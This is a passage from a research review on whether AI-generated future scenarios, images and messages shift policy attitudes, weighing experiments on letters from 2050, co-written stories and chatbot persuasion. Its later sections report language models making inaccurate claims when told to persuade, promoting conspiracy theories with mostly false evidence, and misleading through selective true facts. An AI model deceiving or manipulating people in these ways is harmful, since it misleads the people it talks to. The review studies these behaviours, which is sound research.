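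In their commentary *Visualizing greener cities*, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) ask whether the images worked through their realism, their colours, the people in them or the accompanying text. The study's design does not settle this, or how far people were judging the bill rather than an attractive street. The images showed what the bill would bring if it succeeded, but not the cost, the construction or a commuter who still needed a car. The letters from 2050, by contrast, mentioned the taxes.

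*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans. Some participants read a short call for climate action, and others saw the same call with an AI-generated image of a flood, wildfire or hurricane. Those who saw an image were less willing to make personal sacrifices for climate action, as measured on a seven-point scale.

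In the first experiment, willingness averaged 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with a schematic image and 4.5 with a realistic one. The gain was borderline significant for the schematic image and not significant for the realistic one. The second experiment, with new images, found no significant differences. The realistic images did arouse more fear, sadness and guilt in both experiments, so participants were paying attention to them.

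The third experiment reused the realistic images from the second and asked people whether they thought they were looking at a photograph. Willingness to make sacrifices averaged 4.8 with text alone, 4.9 among people who took the image for a photograph, and 4.3 among those who suspected AI or were unsure. But those who doubted the image may already have been less willing before they saw it. It is safer to compare everyone who saw the unlabelled image with everyone who read only text. Bünzli and Eppler do not report this comparison, but it can be estimated. They count 148 people who took the image for a photograph, and if about a third of the 1,494 participants saw the unlabelled image, that group's average was about 4.5, roughly 0.3 points below text alone. The image probably reduced willingness in this experiment, although the same images had made no significant difference in the second.

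The two projects differed in more than whether their images were hopeful or frightening. People in one were asked about a specific bill that would improve the streets in the pictures, and people in the other were asked to give something up for a general cause. Their results therefore don't show that hopeful images work and frightening ones don't. The satellite stories also count against that conclusion, because they were bleak by design and had the largest effect of all.

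### A Dutch experiment with stories by human authors

de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov (2024), in *Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, tested fictional futures at Maastricht University before language models had a role in such work. The researchers wrote the two stories themselves, of 362 and 288 words, and mention language models only as a possible aid in future studies. One story presents a future made bleak by climate change and the other a future of dependence on imported energy. Their narrators, a gardener and a teacher, come to regret that the Netherlands did not build more nuclear power. The researchers chose the arguments for each story by first asking 150 people which of 12 common arguments would make them more willing to pay.

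The study measured how much real money participants put into a shared fund. Each participant received one or two euros to use in a game that described contributions as taxes for a new nuclear plant that would lower everyone's electricity price. People who had read a story contributed 77% of their money on average, compared with 65% and 67% in two groups that read no story. Both differences are statistically significant. The two stories made different arguments but were equally effective.

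This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a story about the future can affect a costly choice, but the design is weaker than the others because the researchers ran the three groups one after another instead of randomly assigning people to a story or no story. Opinion could have shifted between sessions, and the Dutch government approved two new nuclear plants between the story session and the last comparison session. Contributions in the two comparison sessions were almost identical, which suggests that the news did not affect them, although it did affect what people said they would pay.

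Forty-five people took part in both the first comparison session and the story session, so their contributions can be compared before and after reading. On average, the contributions did not change. De Lint and colleagues conjecture that these participants remembered their earlier choice and repeated it. That is possible, but these were the only people the study measured twice, so the lack of change deserves more weight than the researchers give it.

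This comparison is also the one most likely to show an effect, because the Dutch comparison groups read nothing, whereas the parents who received the status report had the facts without the story. The 10- to 12-point gain could therefore come from the information, from a reminder that nuclear power matters, or from the narrative. The money was real, but it went into a game and not towards a power station, so contributing may reflect a general readiness to cooperate as well as a view on nuclear energy.

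### Messages about a future with AI

Several experiments have tested messages about futures that AI itself might bring. The messages were forecasts and political statements rather than personalised stories, so the experiments show how this content affects policy attitudes without a narrative.

In the largest study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They wrote three fictitious political statements. An optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and a balanced one combined the two. In a comparison group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic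 one lowered it by 2.6.

Each statement ended by promising policies to match its forecast, so the study's design can't show whether readers responded to the forecast or to the proposed policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution and education policies, so the demand for action did not clearly favor a particular measure.

Battiston and colleagues also gave participants a chance to sign a petition on the subject. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced stated willingness by about 3 points. The gap between intending to sign and signing is a reason for caution about the car-free streets experiment, which recorded only whether people said they would sign.

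Changing the date of a predicted future seems to have even less effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or they read no date. People given a date thought automation might come somewhat sooner than they had assumed, but ScienceBlog reports that their support for policy responses barely changed. In some answers, people given the 2060 date worried more about job loss than those given nearer dates.

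A message can also reduce support for regulation by making the future look good. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants about AI's environmental benefits. Those participants became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

### Comparing the experiments

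These messages are hard to rank by strength because the comparison groups read such different things. The strictest test compares a message with the same facts stated plainly. In that test, the letters had no detectable added effect, while the effect of the AI street images was about a third of a standard deviation larger than that of a short description. The Dutch stories and the statements about AI were not tested this way.

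Under random assignment, support rose most clearly for satellite security and an invented transport bill, which few participants can have had firm views on. Support for climate policy and science funding, both long-running political issues, changed little or not at all. Four topics are too few to establish that these messages work better for unfamiliar policies, and each topic was tested with a different format, outcome questions and comparison group. The most useful next experiment would test one familiar and one unfamiliar policy. It would give people the story, the same facts without the story, or nothing, and analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to.

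In the table, a plus sign means more support than in the comparison group.

| Study | Message | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powdthavee and colleagues | AI-written letters from a stranger in 2050 | Same futures as a factual report | Climate package, 1–7 | −0.01 points, not significant |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | AI-written letters from the reader's future child | Same futures as a factual report | Climate package, 1–7 | −0.05 points, not significant |
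| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Co-written story about delayed medical care | Vignette; unrelated writing | Science-funding attitudes | +0.16 SD; +0.10 SD (second not significant) |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Co-written story about a satellite attack | Vignette; unrelated writing | Satellite-security attitudes | +0.54 SD; +0.67 SD |
| Dubey and colleagues, first experiment | AI images of car-free streets | Text; cartoons | Transport bill, 1–10 | +1.0 points; +0.4 points |
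| Bünzli and Eppler, first experiment | Realistic AI images of floods | Text only | Willingness to make sacrifices, 1–7 | +0.3 points, not significant |
| de Lint and colleagues | Stories by human authors about energy futures | No story, in separate sessions | Share of money contributed | +12 and +10 percentage points |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic, balanced or optimistic statement about AI | No statement | Wants politicians to intervene | +6.7, +4.0 or −2.6 percentage points |

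## Why can a message move feelings without moving policy support?

Parents who read letters from 2050 felt more empathy for the people living then than parents who read the status report, but their support for the climate package was no higher. On a seven-point scale, empathy averaged 5.28 after the report, 5.90 after the stranger's letters and 5.81 after the child's. Empathy may have raised support while something else in the letters lowered it, or empathy may have little influence on support. Powdthavee and colleagues' statistics seem to fit the first explanation better, but they can't rule out the second.

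### Splitting an effect into paths

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, in this case empathy. It multiplies two numbers. The stranger's letters raised empathy by 0.63 points compared with the report, and each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 points more support for the package. The path through empathy is therefore worth 0.63 × 0.52 = +0.33 points of support. Whatever does not run through a measured variable is the direct association, which was −0.31:

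path through empathy + direct association = 0.33 − 0.31 = +0.02

The measured total was −0.01, and the other variables in the model account for the small difference. The child's letters gave nearly the same result, with +0.28 through empathy and a direct association of −0.31.

The −0.31 is not independent evidence of a second force cancelling out the effect of empathy. The total effect in the experiment was about zero, and the model's estimate of the part due to empathy was +0.33, so the remainder had to be negative and about the same size.

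The 0.52 estimate is the weak point. Random assignment supports the claim that the letters raised empathy, apart from the problem of parents who skipped a text, but it does not show that empathy raises support. Parents who have worried about the climate for years probably feel more for people in 2050 and also favour the package, whatever they read. If a point of empathy added only 0.1 points of support, the effect through empathy would be 0.06 and the opposing effect would shrink to −0.07. Powdthavee and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and draw no causal conclusion from them.

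A simpler explanation is that the letters moved a feeling less closely linked to policy support. Of the five climate emotions in the survey, motivation to act had the strongest link, with each additional point of motivation associated with 0.57 more points of support. Motivation averaged 3.54 out of 5 after the report and 3.45 and 3.49 after the letters. Fear, hope and guilt did not change detectably either.

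### Why the good future seemed less likely

The letters also made parents less hopeful about the future they were meant to want. Parents rated the likelihood of the good future at 4.70 out of 7 after the report. The rating was 0.42 points lower after the stranger's letters and 0.30 lower after the child's. Parents did not rate the bad future as significantly more likely. Powdthavee and colleagues ran this analysis, which was not preregistered, to look for reasons why support had not risen.

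They suggest that setting two contrasting futures side by side may make the good one seem less achievable. But the report also described both futures, so the contrast alone can't be the reason. The letters differ from the report in how they tell the story. In the bad letter, the policy fails because industry weakens the taxes, misinformation turns the public against them, and politicians reverse the cuts to military spending. The good letter says only that governments "finally came together". The letters therefore give readers far more reasons to expect the policy to fail than to succeed.

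Correct reasoning may also help explain why some parents gave the detailed version a lower rating. A future with cheap solar power, vertical farms and butterflies in a former dustbowl requires more things to go right than a future with a stable climate.

Psychologists would often predict the opposite result. *Selective effects of focusing on spatial details in episodic future thinking* describes the simulation heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily and realistically. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested the idea by asking students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election. *The implicit power of positive thinking* cites experiments in which people who repeatedly imagined good events in their own future came to expect them more.

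How easily people can picture an event may explain the difference. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) argue in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* that imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. The letters did not make 2050 easier to picture than the report did. Ratings of how vivid people's lives in 2050 seemed averaged 5.18 after both the report and the stranger's letters, and 5.10 after the child's. Parents also read each letter only once, and the outcome depended on governments rather than on parents.

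The fall in likelihood is too small to explain the missing effect by itself. In the model, each point of likelihood for the good future went with 0.25 points more support, so a fall of 0.42 points corresponds to a drop in support of about 0.10 points. But the stranger's letters also made the good future look better, by 0.21 points on a scale from bad to good. Each point on that scale went with 0.62 points more support, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.13 points. Even if both links were causal, the good future's greater appeal would have made up for its lower likelihood.

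### Closeness and transportation in co-written stories

Ashkinaze and colleagues predicted in advance that psychological closeness would carry the effect of co-writing a story on policy attitudes. Their estimates, in standard deviations, divide as follows:

| Topic and comparison | Total effect | Through closeness | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding, vignette | +0.16 | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Science funding, unrelated writing | +0.10 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
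| Satellite cybersecurity, vignette | +0.54 | +0.24 | +0.31 |
| Satellite cybersecurity, unrelated writing | +0.67 | +0.54 | +0.12 |

The second row has the same pattern as the letters, with a large positive path and a negative remainder. In the third row, more than half of the effect does not run through closeness, so the satellite stories probably changed attitudes in some other way too. They may have taught people that card payments depend on satellites.

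Transportation, or immersion in the story, added little. An exploratory model combined both studies and compared co-writing with the vignette. Closeness alone accounted for 0.15 SD, the path from closeness through transportation for 0.05, and transportation alone for 0.00. Together, the three paths made up 59% of the effect. The model placed closeness before transportation, but closeness also had the larger share in a version without that ordering. Both groups had a story, however, so the result shows only that immersion does not explain why one kind of story did better than the other.

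The science vignette, the story about the girl with cancer, moved readers without making them more supportive of science funding. They rated its emotional effect on them at 4.57 out of 7, while people who co-wrote a story about their own delayed care rated theirs at 4.02. Yet the vignette readers' support for funding was no higher than that of people who had written about celebrities and colours.

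### Hidden causes of closeness and support

Ashkinaze and colleagues randomised the stories but not the closeness. Following technology news, for example, may lead someone both to find satellites relevant and to want the government to protect them. A hidden cause like this, called a confounder, would make closeness look more influential than it is.

A sensitivity test measures how strong a confounder would have to be to account for the path through closeness. A model predicts closeness and attitudes from each person's group, which leaves part of each unexplained. A confounder would make those unexplained parts rise and fall together. The test increases the assumed correlation until the path through closeness disappears, which happened at about 0.40 for science funding, and at 0.56 and 0.62 for satellites.

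In a simple linear model like this one, these thresholds equal the correlation between closeness and attitudes that remains within the groups. A threshold of 0.40 therefore means that confounders would have to produce the whole observed link. That would take strong confounding, but the link was present even without a message. Among people who had only written about celebrities and colours, each additional SD of closeness went with 0.42 SD more support for science funding and 0.59 SD more for satellite security, compared with 0.41 and 0.62 among all participants.

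Measuring closeness and attitudes in the same questionnaire adds to the problem. People who tend to give high ratings, or who have guessed the purpose of the study, will score high on both. The questions also overlap. Participants were asked whether satellite cybersecurity felt relevant to their lives as one measure of closeness, and how important it was to them personally as one measure of attitude.

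Experiments that try to change psychological distance directly give a better idea of its influence. In *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) combined results from correlational and experimental studies. In the 40 correlational studies, people who felt climate change was more distant took less action (r = −0.24). In the 34 experimental studies, with 57,855 participants, attempts to reduce distance had almost no effect (r = 0.03, or roughly 0.06 SD).

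Some of these attempts may have failed to make climate change feel closer. Those that targeted several dimensions of distance did better than those that targeted one. The As-If Machine greatly increased closeness, so it could have a larger effect than most. Still, the gap between the two results is a strong reason to think mediation estimates based on correlations are too high.

### Crystallised attitudes

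Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, but attitudes moved much more on satellites. Their preferred explanation is that attitudes to science funding were more crystallised, meaning that people had settled views which a new message could move only a little. They offer four indicators:

- **Link with closeness:** an extra SD of closeness went with 0.62 SD more support for satellite security, but only 0.41 SD more for science funding.
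- **News coverage:** of about 8 million American news stories over two years, 493 contained the phrase "science funding", while 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity.
- **Ideology:** in the comparison groups, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% for satellites.
- **Comments:** 13.7% of participants' comments in the science study referred to views or knowledge they already had, compared with 6.5% in the satellite study.

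The indicators agree, but none is strong. Ideology explains only 3.9% of the variation, which is surprisingly little for a settled political issue. Poor measurement could also explain the weaker link with closeness. The science score used only two questions, including the hard one about the NIH's budget. Random error in a score weakens its link with other measures and makes a message's effect look smaller in standard deviations.

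Ashkinaze and colleagues tested five other explanations. They found no sign that the gap came from changes to the interface, differences between the samples, similarity between the stories and the questions, or ratings already near the top of the scales. The science vignette's greater emotional force could explain about a fifth of the gap in the comparison with vignettes. None of these tests addresses random error in the science questions.

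Another experiment suggests that views which look settled can still move. Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, asked 2,346 Americans to rate the harm from current levels of carbon dioxide (CO2) from 0 to 100, before and after reading a short passage by ChatGPT. One passage, about damage to food chains, raised the average rating from 42 to 53 among people who started at 70 or below. It made no significant difference among the more concerned, who stayed at about 86, as we would expect if their beliefs had crystallised.

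But a passage about how CO2 helps plants grow lowered the more concerned group's average from 87 to 63, so their views could change. The first passage may have told them little they didn't already believe, and their scores had little room to rise.

Banerjee and Momsen also found a gap between belief and behaviour. Participants could search pages of numbers for particular digits, and each correct page could earn a donation for a carbon-offset charity. After reading, the groups given the positive and negative passages differed by 23 points in how harmful they thought CO2 was, but both attempted about six of the ten pages on average.

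### Details that invite disbelief

A specific detail helps readers picture a story but can also give them a reason to reject it. In the science study, the 14-month wait for a specialist came up in 29% of the substantive comments about what had worked and 22% of those about what hadn't. One participant thought the wait was too long for the medical problems in the story. In the satellite study, implausibility was the most common complaint, at 37%, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

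Complaints about plausibility were more common in the study where attitudes moved more, so disbelief can't be the main reason the two studies differ. It could still weaken the effect on individuals. Participants who found their story more realistic also reported more closeness and more support for the policy, though people who already favoured it may have been readier to believe the story.

Disbelief is a more plausible explanation for the letters, which made the good future seem less likely. Parents who received the child's letters rated them 4.55 out of 7 for realism, only a little above the midpoint. The survey did not ask the other groups this question, so it is not known whether the report seemed more realistic than the letters.

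### Personal trouble crowding out the policy

A story about one person's trouble may lead readers to think about that person instead of the policy. News researchers distinguish between episodic and thematic frames. An episodic frame presents an issue through individual cases or specific events, while a thematic frame gives background and tends to use statistics (political scientist Shanto Iyengar, quoted in Springer and Harwood, 2023). Pat's letter is largely episodic, and the status report is closer to thematic.

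*Framing Persuasive Appeals* (2008) reports two experiments on these frames. Participants read a newspaper column against mandatory minimum sentences, which prevent judges from giving a shorter sentence than the law sets. Some versions featured a woman who had received a harsh sentence, and another made the case thematically. The woman's story stirred more emotion, and readers who felt sympathy and pity for her were more opposed to the policy. But once the analysis accounted for this emotional effect, the thematic column was more persuasive. This closely resembles the letters result and has the same weakness, because the experiments randomised which column participants read but not how much sympathy they felt.

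In the science study, about 13% of the substantive complaints came from participants who said they had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. But the satellite stories were just as personal and had a large effect, so a personal focus does not always distract people from the policy. A personal focus also explains the letters poorly, since Pat discusses taxes, subsidies and military spending at length.

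### A missing link between the harm and the remedy

Someone can accept that a harm is serious without seeing how the proposed policy would prevent it. This may explain the difference between the science and satellite studies at least as well as crystallised attitudes do. After a story about an attack on satellites, the case for spending more on satellite security is obvious, even if the story never explains how the security works. But after a story about a late medical appointment, readers will see the case for a larger research budget only if they believe that the budget pays for training grants, that the grants produce specialists, and that more specialists would shorten the wait.

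Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the science stories were slightly closer in wording to the attitude questions than the satellite stories were, but this similarity does not make the remedy any clearer. The letters, by contrast, repeatedly state that the policies worked but give a reader who doubts this no reason to believe it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest switching off parts of their system one at a time, for example by removing the AI's suggestions while keeping the personal details. That would show which part matters, but not why. A test of the four explanations would change the story's content and keep everything else the same:

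| Explanation | What to vary in the medical story | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Crystallised attitudes | Whether people wrote a defence of their own view a week earlier | Less change in support among those who did, despite the same gain in closeness |
| Details that invite disbelief | A wait of 4 months or 14 months | More support after the shorter wait |
| Personal trouble crowding out the policy | With or without a passage on how many other patients are waiting | More support with the passage |
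| Missing link to the remedy | With or without an explanation of how grants would shorten waits | More support with the explanation |

Researchers could assign all four features at random and combine them in 16 versions, so that every participant contributes to every comparison. They should ask about support several days after the questions on closeness and emotion, so that one set of answers is less likely to influence the other. A similar test of the letters could add an account of how the climate policy overcame its opponents, and check whether the good future then seems more likely.

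The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions of one feature. It would need about four times as many to detect whether one feature changes the effect of another by the same amount.

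## Are stories more persuasive than facts when a language model writes them?

In conversation, facts are more persuasive. In the largest experiments on the subject, chatbots instructed to present facts and evidence moved people's opinions by about 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8.3 points for chatbots instructed to tell stories. There is much less evidence on single messages. In the closest test so far, the letters from 2050 changed policy support no more than a factual report of the same futures did.

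### Short policy messages from early models

By late 2022, language models could write policy messages that were about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write short messages in favour of several policies. Some of their 4,829 American participants read one of these messages, others read a message by a member of the public, and a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

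The AI's messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points, compared with the control group. Messages written by the public raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points respectively, and the differences between the AI and human authors could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, on a carbon tax and three other policies, the AI's messages raised support by 3.2 points. The human authors were survey participants, not campaigners, so matching them isn't a demanding standard.

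In the assault weapons experiment, about 94% of those who read an AI message thought a person had written it. Even so, in the two experiments with human messages, readers rated the AI author as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers. The largest difference was that the AI author seemed less inclined to tell stories. The early models therefore matched the public's persuasiveness mainly with arguments, and these experiments can't show whether stories would have done better.

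### Storytelling and information as instructions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The 707 issues covered subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, exchanged messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

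The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The storytelling instruction was to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives, and the information instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. The table compares each with the basic instruction, in points out of 100. It also gives the number of checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment, which used only leading commercial models.

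| Instruction | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Any mix of the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate, in the style of the UK Parliament | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic | – | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
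| Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views first | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Storytelling chatbots were persuasive, but no more so than chatbots with the basic instruction. The estimated difference was −0.02 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so any average benefit from the storytelling instruction must be very small. Chatbots with the information instruction were more persuasive than storytelling chatbots in all four sets of conversations, by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

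Models that were free to combine all the strategies did worse than models that concentrated on information, although stories might still be useful alongside other strategies.

### How much the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information instruction to information density, meaning the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the first two experiments, information-led conversations contained about six more claims than story-led ones. At that rate, the extra claims would add about 1.8 points, close to the observed differences in persuasion of 1.7 to 2.1 points.

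However, the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to give facts can also change a conversation's tone and length. The estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is also uncertain because there were only eight instructions to compare. It is 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

The number of claims doesn't explain all the results of the third experiment. Models that emphasised other people's agreement made 12 claims per conversation, nearly as many as the debating models, yet were less persuasive than models with the basic instruction. A claim that most people support a policy can be checked, but it gives no reason to think the policy will work. Storytelling models also made more claims than the basic ones without persuading people more. The content of the claims probably matters as well as their number.

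### AI against debaters and canvassers

Information also seems to explain why AI now beats expert human persuaders in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants talked to either a person or an AI system without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

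The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. In these contests, every AI model was told to persuade with information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The results therefore show how persuasive AI can be with facts, but not with stories.

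The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though this improvement could be due to chance. They were still 4.1 points behind.

Second, the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed. It had been replying with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

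The limits also reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it had understood them. This supports the idea that the AI's lead depends on how much information it provides. But the limits changed speed, length and claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters also made only four or five claims per conversation and still matched the slowed AI, so they must have been doing something else well.

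In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, so stories don't seem to explain the persuaders' success. This evidence is weak, because the category mixes stories with other approaches and the persuaders chose their own methods.

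The last experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was again told to give facts, this time about what an individual donation achieves. A future-scenario message also describes the consequences of a choice, but the consequences here were real and a donor could check them.

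### Persuasion and accuracy

The information instruction, which was the most persuasive, also produced less accurate conversations. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share rated accurate fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% under the information instruction. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

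These errors may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary information instruction. That test was weak, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

People are poor at noticing such errors during a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

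False claims matter more when the position itself is false. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for or against it. In three of the four experiments the model was a version of GPT-4o, and the average changes in belief, in points out of 100, were as follows:

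| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the truthfulness instruction, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. The instruction cut its success at promoting them by roughly two-thirds but did not significantly affect debunking. When the standard model promoted a theory, the instruction reduced the share of its claims that were false from 23% to 6%.

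Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect while making mostly true claims. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so checking that each sentence is true isn't enough to show that a message is honest.

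Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models, using prompts that allowed invented evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and 41% to 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false. GPT-5.2 mostly produced arguments against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. In every experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

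The two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether falsehoods help a persuader, but they covered different kinds of claim. Policy questions usually have true evidence on both sides, so a model can make a strong case without inventing any. The fact-checking system rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so a truthful model had much less evidence to offer for them.

An instruction to be truthful could apply to the claims a letter from 2050 makes about how a policy works, but not to invented scenes such as Pat's wedding.

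### AI-written stories and human-written stories

A separate question is whether language models write stories as well as people do. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) compared ChatGPT's stories with human-written ones that researchers had already used in studies and campaigns. In three preregistered experiments, the AI's stories were often as persuasive as the human ones. Readers were less immersed in the AI's stories in one experiment and equally immersed in both kinds in the other two.

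Readers also argued back less against the AI's stories than against the human ones in two experiments, and about as much in the third. Transportation theory predicts that people who argue back less will be more persuaded, so we might have expected the AI's stories to persuade readers more than the human ones did. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent and logical writing makes its stories believable, while its lack of lived experience limits them. Chu said in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* that AI "is still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are".

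*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), a study of local decision-making, gives some support to the point about lived experience. It tested AI-written stories built from people's experiences, their opinions, or both. The choice of material affected some measures of how readers felt about other people, but the stories that combined experiences and opinions did not inspire the trust the researchers had predicted. The researchers think suspicion may be part of the reason, since 48% of readers suspected that AI had written those stories, compared with 28% for a control text that AI had not written. Suspicion was far rarer in Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiment, although the two studies asked about it differently.

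The voice that delivers a story may also affect how persuasive it is. In *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024), an experiment on correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines, a human voice changed attitudes more than an AI voice did, especially when the message was a story. Listeners found the human speaker more credible, but this did not explain the extra advantage with stories. If this holds for other topics, a letter from a future child may persuade less when a synthetic voice reads it.

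These studies compare authors, materials or voices. None of them shows whether an AI-written story persuades people more than an AI-written factual argument of the same length.

### From a chatbot to a letter from 2050

The chatbot experiments are by far the best evidence on how stories and facts compare in AI persuasion, but they apply only partly to messages about future scenarios. One reason is that "storytelling" meant something different in them. A chatbot that tells stories in a debate is still openly arguing for a position, and it has no personal experiences to share. Participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI model, so they had reason to discount an anecdote about its life. In the stories that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested, by contrast, the participant is the main character and nobody openly argues for a policy.

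Conversation also suits facts better than stories. A chatbot can answer each objection with new evidence, but the user has to keep stopping to reply, which probably makes it hard to become absorbed in a story. Someone reading a letter can't get answers to objections but can read without interruption. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions only in conversations, so their results don't show which approach works best in a one-way message such as a letter.

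The larger experiments compared conversations with single messages. A 200-word message by GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the message changed opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation was 52% more persuasive. In smaller studies of controversial issues in the United States, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The larger experiments deserve more weight because they could detect differences of a few points. Even in those experiments, a single short message had most of the effect of a conversation. These results can't be compared directly with those for the letters from 2050, because the 200-word messages were compared with no persuasion at all and the letters with a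 factual report.

The findings on personalisation apply more easily. Giving the chatbots facts about participants, such as their initial opinions and reasons, made the chatbots only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to their readers. Both results fit the letters experiment, in which a signature from the reader's own child made no detectable difference. They are less informative about the As-If Machine, where participants put their own lives into the story as they wrote it.

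Finally, the two kinds of experiment used different kinds of "facts". The chatbots offered evidence about the present that people could look up, whereas the status report from 2050 listed imagined outcomes. A letter from 2050 could also include real evidence. For example, Pat could describe what a carbon tax had already achieved in another country by 2025. It is an open question whether that would persuade more readers or just spoil the story.

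## Do the effects last, and do they appear outside experiments?

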